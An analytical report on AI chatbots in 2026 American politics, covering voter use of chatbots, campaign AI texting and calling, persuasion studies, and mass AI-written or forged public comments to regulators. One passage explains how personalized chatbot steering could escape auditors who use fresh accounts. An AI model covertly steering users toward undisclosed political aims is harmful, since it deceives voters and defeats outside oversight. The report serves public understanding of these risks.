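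These percentages understate how common the practice is among voters, because people use chatbots for so many other things. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms, or 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people. If each had come from a different person, nearly half of the participants would have discussed the election with the assistant, but a few enthusiasts probably account for many of them. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. Many more were likely to come across it in the AI summaries above Google's search results.

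The share also rises as the vote approaches. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September figure. Any persuasive effect of conversations this late has the least time to fade before people vote.

Most people wanted facts, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data published by Anthropic, found the same. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters also said they relied on chatbots for minor offices that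 get little news coverage. One man in West Virginia spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT.

Velez and colleagues argue that people who bring up politics with a chatbot probably follow it more closely than most, which makes them harder to persuade. That is reasonable for a Senate race but less convincing for a county judge, about whom even an engaged voter may know nothing. The field experiments on human campaigning found the largest effects in contests where party labels give voters no guidance. An eight-week experiment that brought up basic income in conversations about other topics provides little evidence about how a chatbot would influence a voter who asks it which judge to choose.

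### The influence of chatbot providers

Some voters have received direct recommendations from chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude about strategic voting in the Los Angeles mayoral primary because she wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. The advice followed from her goal, but many voters with the same goal could get the same advice. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has no stake in the race and may not know that its product is favoring a candidate.

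Bias of this kind can arise without a secret instruction. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may pick out facts that reinforce the way a person already leans, so that they "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." This would seldom change a vote. But Batista added that companies don't disclose how they train their models or choose sources, which makes other biases hard for outsiders to find. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the chatbots studied were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they associated with particular candidates shifted over time.

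OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told NPR that it monitors its models to keep their answers politically neutral, and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes similar efforts to measure and prevent political bias. In the summer of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, proposed a policy under which steering a chatbot toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" might count as consumer fraud, according to The New Republic.

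Enforcing such a rule depends on detecting the steering. Velez and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this, because persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Outsiders could ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. A company that pushed a general ideology instead of a single policy would have to change more answers, so it would be detected sooner. Personalization makes detection harder. The assistant in their experiment argued for a basic income with some people and against it with others, depending on what each had said in a survey. An auditor who always used a new account, with no history or stated opinions, could miss this entirely.

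### How voters react to AI outreach

A company risks losing users if they notice persuasion, and a campaign that contacts voters through AI similarly risks its reputation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about. Each then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk to them. The campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, to either inform or persuade them. The table shows how much each choice changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

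| Answer | AI instead of a human (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |
| Finds the outreach acceptable | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Feels a threat to their freedom | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| Would avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
| Thinks worse of the organization | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

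People disapproved of the AI but were as willing to talk to it as to a human. They penalized both the use of AI and the attempt to persuade, so a chatbot that only informs was about as acceptable as a human who tries to persuade. Combining the two did not add a further penalty, though the researchers had expected it to, and in Britain the combination was somewhat less damaging than the two penalties added together. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward. People who already saw AI as risky penalized the organization more.

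The half-point drop in people's opinion of the organization is about 0.4 SD, which is a large effect for a one-paragraph description. It may overstate what would happen in a campaign, since the text pointed out both the AI and the campaign's opposing position, and nobody received a call or message. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, telling people that they were talking to an AI did not detectably change how much it persuaded them. Both findings could be true, because disclosure might leave the argument just as convincing while making people think less of whoever sent it.

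Any backlash against the invitation could matter most among people who never talk to the chatbot. By Chen and colleagues' figures, their unpaid Meta ad reached more than 5,000 accounts for each person it persuaded. Nobody has measured whether seeing the invitation turns people against the sponsor's side, but if it did so for even one in 5,000 of those who saw it, that would cancel the gain.

Opponents can also attack the chatbot's credibility. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Before the conversation, some read that the model's training data favored sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's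 chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to that party.

This stronger warning reduced the change in people's beliefs by 28%, and the text alone reduced it by 23%. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% reversed their view without a warning and 22% did so after the stronger one. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more. Afterwards, they trusted AI slightly less and were less willing to use it again to test their opinions.

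That still leaves almost three-quarters of the effect, so a campaign can't rely on accusations of bias to protect its supporters from persuasion by chatbots. In this case the chatbot was telling people what most economists think. A party that persuaded its voters to distrust AI would make them less likely to believe a chatbot's accurate corrections as well as its misleading claims.

A neutral warning may avoid some of that damage. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, found that short warnings cut persuasion by about half, with no detectable fall in people's general trust in AI (the estimate was 0.8 points on a 100-point scale). Participants read that anyone can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present only one side. Some also learned which side their chatbot would take, but this had no detectable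 additional effect. A government or a platform could therefore use one general notice for every chatbot without finding out what each had been told to argue. However, participants saw the warning immediately before the conversation, and people may stop reading a notice they see every day.

### Small effects and close elections

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have greatly overestimated generative AI's effect on elections. Before 2024, when countries with nearly half the world's population held elections, commentators had predicted a flood of convincing fakes and widespread manipulation of voters. Simon and Altay judge that AI mattered much less than familiar problems such as politicians' willingness to lie.

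Their explanation is mostly about voters rather than the technology. People come to an election with loyalties they may have held since childhood and group identities that shape how they interpret the news. They encounter far more information than they can read, so one more message rarely reaches them, and they are selective about whom they trust. When new facts reach them, they tend to adjust their beliefs a little without changing how they vote. Commercial advertisers have the same difficulty. Raising an advertising budget by 1% typically raises sales by only about 0.1%, and that effect has been shrinking for decades.

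Simon and Altay also think the alarm is itself harmful, since it may lower people's trust in elections and distract from older threats such as laws that keep people from voting. They suggest that the alarm persists partly because people consistently believe others are easier to manipulate than they are.

The eight-week experiment supports the central part of this argument, that reaching people is harder than persuading them. The record of 2024 is weaker support now than when the argument was made, because many more people use chatbots, which have since outperformed expert human persuaders in text conversations. If AI had little influence in 2024 because few voters discussed politics with it, that could change as more voters do.

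The usual reply is that a small effect can decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues say of their own result. Suppose half of the voters on a ballot measure use the same chatbot, and its hidden slant moves 1% of them from no to yes. The measure gains half a percentage point, enough to pass if it would otherwise have received between 49.5% and 50%. Very few contests end that close. The shift would be even smaller for a well-known candidate. If only 9% of the 4-point shift toward Kamala Harris that Lin and colleagues measured survived in everyday use, it would be less than half a point.

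By itself, this reply applies to almost anything, since even a well-run postcard campaign can decide a close enough election. It is a stronger argument about a chatbot company than about a candidate. A candidate has to guess which races will be close and pay to contact voters in each one, while the opponent does the same and their efforts largely cancel out. A company could give its chatbot one instruction that applied to every race, at almost no extra cost, and no opponent would be in the conversation to respond.

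## AI texting and calling in real campaigns

A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, whereas people who open ChatGPT have already chosen to talk to one. In 2026, campaigns mostly found people by text message, through companies whose AI systems answer anyone who replies. The available figures suggest that each conversation costs several dollars, nearly all of it spent on texting people who never reply.

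### How the systems work

A campaign starts with a list of voters' cell phone numbers, often limited to people it considers undecided, and supplies the material the chatbot will use. At Convos, a startup that launched in 2025, this includes candidate biographies, policies and event details, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. The companies probably give the documents to an existing model and tell it to answer from them. They usually call this training the AI, but a candidate's website contains far too little text to train a language model. Answering from the documents should keep the chatbot close to what the campaign has approved, though it can still misread a document or say something false when the documents don't cover a question.

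*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) cites the Republican strategist Eric Wilson, who explained that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when somebody replies. Convos advises clients to keep the first text short, with a sentence of introduction and a question. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, says the AI answers replies within 30 seconds, in any language.

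Staff approve the material in advance, but they don't necessarily check each reply. IONCandidate, a system that the companies aKillion and Subtext launched in June 2026, answers in the candidate's voice. Subtext says the system needs no manual oversight, although it passes sensitive or complicated conversations to a human. Checking every reply would be expensive. If a staff member paid $25 an hour took 20 seconds to approve a reply, each approval would cost 14 cents, nearly three times the computing cost of a whole conversation in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

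Campaigns also get data from these conversations. IONCandidate adds every exchange to the voter's file, so a campaign can group people by what they have said instead of by age or neighborhood. Convos tells clients which questions and complaints come up most often. Only one or two people in a hundred answer these texts, so the data may not represent all voters as a poll is meant to, although aKillion's founder, Aaron Sheeks, calls it "real polling data". A campaign that changed its message to suit the replies might be catering mostly to people who are unusually angry or unusually interested in politics.

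Texting also removes some of the advantage chatbots had in experiments. They were more persuasive than expert humans mostly because they wrote faster and at greater length, and text messages have to be short.

### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

The best-documented example comes from Wisconsin, where Chris Taylor, a liberal judge and former Democratic legislator, won a seat on the state supreme court in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, an outside group supporting Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Its cofounder Joe Bachman had noticed that, less than two months before the election, most residents still didn't know whom to vote for. The group had previously raised $5 million to support three justices in Pennsylvania.

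The opening text introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and more than 10,000 responded. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* also reports more than 10,000 conversations, in less than three weeks.

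A more precise but less well-sourced set of figures is 1,172,587 voters texted, 21,316 conversations and about $84,000 spent. If these are right, the group paid 7 cents per voter and $3.94 per conversation, close to the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid through Meta ads. If there were only 10,000 conversations, each cost $8.40.

At five cents a conversation, computing would account for about $1,100 of the $84,000. Most of the rest went to contacting the 98% of voters who didn't reply. Making the AI free would therefore save about 1% of the total, while raising the reply rate from 1.8% to 3.6% would halve the cost of a conversation.

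AI makes more difference to how many replies a campaign can handle. At ten minutes each, 21,316 conversations would take about 3,550 hours, or 170 hours a day for three weeks. Human texters can hold several conversations at once, but a small group would still struggle to find enough texters at short notice.

The cost of persuading somebody is harder to estimate. If each conversation had the lasting effect of 5 percentage points that Chen and colleagues assumed, $3.94 per conversation comes to $79 per persuaded voter. But many replies to a political text are probably only a word or two. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, another AI texting firm, told Javaid that 10% to 20% of people who respond exchange ten or more texts. If the same was true in Wisconsin, and only those longer conversations had the 5-point effect, each persuaded voter cost between about $390 and $790.

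Voters know little about judges, so the effect could also have been larger than 5 points, but the published figures are for texts and replies, not votes.

### Why the 20-point win is not evidence

Taylor won by about 20 points, but many other factors explain the result better than the texts do. WisPolitics reported that about a week before the vote, the ad-tracking firm AdImpact had found $1.4 million in media purchases by Taylor's campaign and $142,000 by the conservative candidate, Maria Lazar.

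The fundraising gap was already wide in February. *Chris Taylor launches first Supreme Court ad with big funding edge* (2026), a press release that month from the Wisconsin Democratic Party (WisDems), reported that Taylor had raised $820,000 in the latest period and Lazar $190,000. After Lazar lost, some conservatives wanted the state Republican chair fired and others blamed Lazar's campaign, according to Urban Milwaukee headlines.

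Also, too few people replied to the texts to produce a 20-point margin, which would be 200,000 votes even if only a million were cast. If all 21,316 people who replied had switched from Lazar to Taylor, the margin would have changed by about 43,000 votes. With a 5-point effect on those who replied, about 1,070 of them would have changed their minds.

The opening text may have raised turnout even among people who never replied. In Mann and Haenschen's analysis, a text from a stranger raises turnout by 0.58 percentage points in low-profile elections. If that applied here, the texts got about 6,800 more people to vote, at $12 each. These voters were undecided, so many may have chosen Lazar. If 60% chose Taylor, she gained about 1,360 net votes, at $62 each. By these rough figures, a plain reminder that any campaign could have sent was worth about as much as the AI conversations.

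A low reply rate also helps explain why, in earlier turnout experiments, texts with staff available to answer questions did little better than other texts. If 1.8% of recipients reply, and the conversation makes them ten percentage points more likely to vote, turnout across the list rises by 0.18 percentage points.

Defend Our Courts could have measured the effect of its texts on turnout by leaving a random tenth of its list untexted. That would have given it a comparison group of about 117,000 people, enough to detect a difference of half a percentage point with reasonable confidence. It would also have saved about $8,400. Wisconsin's public records would have shown who voted, but measuring persuasion would also have required a survey.

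### Use in the midterms

Convos worked with about 10 campaigns in its first year. Carroll told Javaid that it aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached roughly half that number by July. By then, Vector Political had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The table compares the reported results.

| Program | Texts or people | Replies or conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
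| Wisconsin, established reports | Over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Wisconsin, more precise figures | 1,172,587 people | 21,316 | 1.8% |
| Vector Political, 2026 to July | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% |
| IONCandidate, one campaign | Nearly 71,000 texts | About 1,400 | 2% |

Santalucia put the response rate much higher, at 5% to 10% of people. This fits Vector's totals if each person got about 4 to 12 texts, which is possible, particularly if the total includes the AI's replies. A campaign comparing vendors would need to know whether each one counts people or texts, and whether it counts a request to stop texting as a response.

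Subtext advertises a peak response rate of 4.77%, but its one detailed example had a rate of 2%. It reports that nearly 14% of those who engaged became donors, making 115 contributions in total. Since 14% of 1,400 is almost 200, "engaged" apparently means something narrower than "responded". At Wisconsin's 7 cents per text, each contribution would have cost $43, so the program would have made money only if the average donation was larger. The company also claims that people open 98% of text messages. This must be an estimate, because senders can't tell whether an ordinary text has been opened, and people who glance at a notification haven't necessarily read the argument.

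Vendors say many of their clients don't want publicity. Santalucia attributed this partly to candidates guarding a technique that works and partly to uncertainty about how the public will react. The campaigns that do speak publicly may therefore not be typical.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the team of Ace Parsi, a Democrat who challenged Representative Riley Moore in heavily Republican West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters even though Parsi was "personally pretty against AI". He had also drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lacked their communities' support. He called using the chatbots probably the most complicated choice of the campaign, because he wanted people to feel that someone was listening to them. His decision to use AI despite the risk of looking inconsistent suggests how much a campaign with little chance of winning may value conversations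 it couldn't otherwise hold.

Some of the strongest criticism comes from companies that sell texting without generative AI, which have a commercial reason to object. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told Javaid that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, though immediate disclosure would make it much better. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, warned that chatbots can give false information and that users can get them to say "pretty horrific things" in a candidate's voice. An opponent could use a screenshot of a single such message against the candidate.

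Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Public Radio that AI makes it possible to spread misinformation on a large scale while responding to events almost as they happen. Limiting a chatbot to approved documents doesn't address this concern, because the campaign could approve misleading ones.

Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, doubts that AI can make political texting effective again after campaigns have overused it. One Ohio voter described getting up to five political texts a day without knowing who sent them. Each campaign gains from sending another text, but the extra texts annoy people and make them less likely to read those from any campaign. If AI makes replies more valuable, campaigns have a reason to send even more. Apple has also added features that move unsolicited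 texts out of the main inbox. If such filters halved the share of people who saw the Wisconsin texts, the cost of a conversation would double to nearly $8, an increase far larger than any savings from a cheaper model.

The reply rates support a prediction by Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University. When researchers published their results on chatbots and candidates in December 2025, Porter told The Spokesman-Review that getting people to engage with such chatbots at all would be very hard outside experiments.

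### AI callers

AI phone calls have a longer history than AI texting but have spread less in American campaigns. In 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023) reports that Ashley made thousands of calls to likely primary voters. Ashley could speak more than 20 languages, which the campaign considered useful in a diverse district.

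Some voters had thorough conversations, while many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's automated phone line, spokesperson Joe Bachman told iNFOnews. Bachman, apparently the same consultant who later helped start the Wisconsin texting program, said at the time that nothing could replace a live conversation between people. Daniels lost the primary, but neither that loss nor Taylor's win is evidence of whether the calls or texts worked.

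India's 2024 general election involved AI calls on a far larger scale. One of the country's biggest messaging companies told Wired that campaigns had made more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began. Typically, a politician's cloned voice greeted the voter by name and then delivered a recorded message. These calls were personalized, but voters couldn't ask questions.

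In April 2026, a Republican operative still described AI agents that persuade voters by phone as something for the future, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Meanwhile, AI has made some ordinary calling cheaper by helping campaigns write their own software. In *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology for the left, describes a congressional campaign whose two engineers built a system for canvassing, phone banking and data analysis. The campaign placed 1.5 million calls at roughly a quarter of the usual cost per call. Higher Ground Labs calls this phone banking, so people were apparently still doing the talking. Most people don't pick up, so the cost per conversation would be higher than the cost per call.

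A campaign can avoid paying for calls and texts if voters come to it. When Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, his AI avatar answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day YouTube livestream, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement*. Anno finished fifth among 56 candidates and later won a seat in the upper house of parliament. But people who seek out a candidate's avatar are already curious about the candidate. The undecided voters on the Wisconsin list had shown no such interest, so reaching them cost money.

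### How the law affects the price

American law makes AI voices much harder to use than AI texts. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a campaign needs a person's consent before calling their cell phone with an artificial or recorded voice. In 2024, robocalls imitating President Joe Biden told New Hampshire residents to skip the Democratic primary. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, then ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Campaigns can still make AI-voice calls to people who have consented, although Wisconsin Public Radio summarizes the ruling as making such calls illegal. They can also make up to three in 30 days to a home landline without consent.

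People who receive an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. If an AI call costs 40 cents, as in the earlier example, and one recipient in a thousand sues and wins $500, the expected cost of a call rises to 90 cents, more than half of it from lawsuits. This legal risk probably helps explain why AI callers remained rare after 2023 even though the technology improved.

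The consent rule also favors campaigns that already have an audience. A campaign with a million supporters who have agreed to receive calls can use an AI voice to remind them to vote or ask them for money, while a new candidate has few such people to call. The rule makes AI calls more useful for mobilization than for persuasion, because hardly any undecided voters will have given consent.

Campaigns can avoid the consent rules for texts more easily than those for AI voice calls. The text rules cover automated messages, but a campaign can text strangers if a person presses the send button, as a post on tombedor.dev explains. A worker who earns $25 an hour and sends 2,000 texts an hour adds just over a cent to the price of each. The blogger suspected that political texts from someone called Emma, whose replies sometimes came quickly and sometimes took hours, were sent this way. The Supreme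 Court narrowed the definition of automatic dialing equipment in 2021, so campaigns that text from a voter list may not need a person to press send. The rule for AI voice calls applies even when a person dials, because it covers the voice itself.

Disclosure laws add very little to the price of AI outreach. Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule in July 2026. Convos already encourages clients to disclose, and its cofounder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections that some people seem more willing to reply when they know they are texting an AI. Missey's evidence is anecdotal and he sells the product, and the survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggests that disclosure might still lose a campaign goodwill.

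Many states have passed other laws on political AI, but few apply to these conversations. KSL counts 29 states that ban political deepfakes or require campaigns to label AI-generated images, video or voices. A text conversation contains none of these, so a chatbot could give a misleading account of an opponent's record without breaking such a law.

AI companies have their own rules, which can be stricter than the law. OpenAI barred developers from building campaign applications in January 2024 and suspended the maker of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Its October 2025 policy still prohibited political campaigning. Anthropic relaxed its rules in 2025, replacing a broad ban on campaign content with a narrower one on deceiving voters or using AI to target them.

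Companies would find it hard to enforce these rules through their models, which rarely refused political work in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le. They can instead close a customer's account, which would be especially damaging in the last weeks before an election. A texting firm that switched to an open model might lose less persuasiveness than the survey experiments suggest, because the best models have little advantage in a short text.

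## Advocacy letters, public comments and covert influence

The Wisconsin texting program spent nearly all its money on people who never replied. By contrast, a group that wants to influence a regulator or a legislature can reach its audience for almost nothing, because that audience is a handful of officials, email is free, and the law often requires agencies to accept public comments.

Unlike voters, officials also use letters to gauge how many people care about an issue. The thousandth letter against a rule rarely contains a new argument, but a thousand letters suggest that many people cared enough to write. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, says in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public comment relies on "some friction, some effort". AI can reduce that effort to zero, and Cabaldon asks how an official would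 then know what matters to the public.

A simple example shows how letters can fail as a signal of public opinion. Suppose an official thinks the public is equally likely to strongly oppose a rule or to hardly care about it. Strong opposition always produces a flood of letters, but if the public hardly cares, a flood arrives only when somebody manufactures one.

| How often somebody manufactures a flood when the public hardly cares | Chance that a flood reflects real opposition |
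|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 5% of the time | 95% |
| 50% of the time | 67% |
| Always | 50% |

In the last row, the official learns nothing from the letters. This also hurts people who really do oppose the rule, because they can no longer prove it by writing. In the contest models, extra campaigning by both sides cancels out and leaves the odds unchanged, but here it also leaves the official less informed.

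Mass fake comments predate LLMs. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. It received about 22 million, of which some 18 million were fake, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). One college student submitted millions. But the fakes were easy to spot, because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38% of the total. AI has since made it nearly free to word each fake comment differently.

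### Letters to state legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would treat AI-written letters as real. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, on these letters and had it write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. They counted the replies because they reasoned that a busy office wouldn't answer a message that looked robotic.

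Across all issues, legislators replied to GPT-3's letters only 2 percentage points less often than to the students' letters. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3's letters got slightly more replies on education, though chance could explain that, and about 4 points fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. The experiment sent roughly 5,400 emails per issue, too few to reliably detect a gap of a point or two, so GPT-3 may have done slightly worse on every issue.

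A reply is a weak measure of influence because an office can send the same polite answer to everyone. Kreps and Kriner did not measure whether any legislator changed position. The result does show that most offices couldn't filter out machine-written mail, even from a model that made some obvious mistakes. In one letter, "Rebecca Johnson" called herself "a single father raising a daughter". Some legislators also noticed that the letters lacked details about the district. Kreps and Kriner thought that a campaign would need human readers to catch such mistakes, which would limit automation. That was reasonable in 2023, but current models rarely make such mistakes, and a campaign with a voter file can supply local details.

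Something similar happened outside an experiment in 2025, when two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them hadn't sent them. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the emails are among the reasons for scrutiny of CiviClick, an advocacy software company also at the center of the best-documented dispute over mass comments.

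### The South Coast comments

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules meant to move buildings from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric models and put a fee on gas ones. The district's staff estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

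Items on the board's agenda usually get fewer than ten comments. The proposed rules to phase out gas furnaces drew more than 30,000 written comments, according to Food Manufacturing's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Rules to Phase Out Gas Furnaces*. Using public records, a Los Angeles Times investigation found that more than 20,000 of them opposed the rules and came through CiviClick (reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign or how much it cost.

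The evidence does not fully support the reprint's headline, although nobody disputes the facts above. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform, and its software can ask people how an issue affects them and turn the answers into a personal email. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign. Several later accounts still present AI authorship as fact, including a letter from California's cities and counties to state legislators.

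It is also unclear whether the people named on the comments had agreed to them. Agency staff contacted 172 of them, and five answered. Two said they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about one. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more, who all said they had sent nothing. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent.

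The five people who answered the agency weren't a random sample, since people who are surprised to find their name on a letter may be more likely to reply. Even in a random sample of five, three denials would be consistent with anything from about 15% to 95% of the comments being forged. Staff also found that several messages under different names had come from a single CiviClick address. That alone doesn't prove forgery, because advocacy companies often submit letters for people who have agreed to it. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the officer's staff had drafted.

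Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about 4% of them sent a comment. That is at least twice the share of voters who answer a campaign's AI texts, but it is believable for people who have taken part in advocacy before.

AI lowers the cost of forging comments far more than the cost of recruiting real people to send them. If each contact cost 7 cents, as in Wisconsin, a campaign that reached 500,000 people and produced 20,000 comments would cost $35,000, or $1.75 per comment. Free writing would hardly reduce this, since the money is spent finding people who agree. A forger doesn't have to find supporters but does have to write the comments. At ten minutes each and $25 an hour, 20,000 original letters would cost about $83,000. If AI wrote them for a cent each, they would cost $200. By these rough figures, forging a varied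 set of letters used to cost more than recruiting real people, and now costs less than 1% as much. This calculation leaves out the legal risk, which may now be the largest cost of forgery.

### Whether the comments changed the vote

Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick's platform "made the ultimate difference". A consultant has a reason to say so, but agency insiders also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so the campaign needed to affect very few people.

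The board also faced other pressures. *On 7-5 vote, AQMD rejects gas appliance surcharge* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that the US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened a legal challenge. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups that also opposed the rules, and some 250 people joined the meeting. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, board members who opposed the rules put the total cost at $7 billion and said that some households would have to pay tens of thousands of dollars. They said the vote was the first time in more than 25 years that the board had rejected a regulation its staff recommended. The threat of a federal lawsuit and the opposition from dozens of local governments could have been enough to produce this rare result without the emails.

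California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote in March 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named on comments against other air-quality rules told reporters they hadn't sent the comments. Another company, Speak4, which also advertises AI tools, ran the campaign that produced those comments.

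### How agencies have responded

One response is to look for machine-written text. Kreps and Kriner cited detectors that were close to 90% accurate. Suppose an agency gets 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them written by AI, and its detector correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It would flag 900 AI comments and 900 written by people, so half of its flags would be wrong. Detecting AI text also doesn't establish whether a comment is genuine, because a resident can use ChatGPT to tidy up a comment expressing their own opinion, and a person can forge a letter without AI.

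California's new law, signed in September 2026, partly reflects this. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may take part in government proceedings, and prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". If Clevinger is right that CiviClick didn't use AI, the ban on AI impersonation wouldn't have covered the South Coast campaign even if every comment had been forged, though other laws against fraud might have.

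Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing that it would create barriers to participation without doing much about fraud (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159*, 2026). The committee then proposed the exception for personal use and the ban on impersonation, which address part of that objection.

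The alternative is to verify who sent a comment instead of checking its text. Federal agencies don't have to do this, according to a commentary published by O'Reilly. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require proof that a human sent each electronic comment. The South Coast district is considering a similar requirement and a secure portal for comments. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that other agencies were considering ways to screen out AI comments (quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process*, 2026).

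Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told Planning Magazine that people may not comment if verification requires too much personal data, and suggested asking for something small, such as a ZIP code. A ZIP code is easy to look up, though, so it would stop only a careless forger. A link that each person must click in their own email is harder to fake. Even then, the agency would learn only that 20,000 people had agreed to a letter, which takes a few seconds, and not that they had cared enough to write one. Kreps and Kriner suggest that officials rely more on polls and town meetings. A poll gives a better estimate than letters of how many people oppose a rule, and attending a meeting shows some commitment because it still takes an evening.

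### Small groups and hired firms

AI writing tools also help people who could never afford staff. Hannah and Paul George, of Kent, England, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours learning the planning system to oppose converting a nearby building into a mosque. They then created Objector, an AI service that scans a planning application for grounds to object, ranks them by likely impact, and writes the letter and a speech for the committee. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, AI may be especially useful to people who face barriers to taking part, such as those with disabilities.

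These users gain most where officials weigh arguments, since one well-founded objection can then matter as much as a thousand. But someone still has to read every letter. If a planner spends ten minutes on each, 20,000 letters take more than 3,300 hours, well over a year of full-time work. The delay also helps objectors, whether or not their arguments are good.

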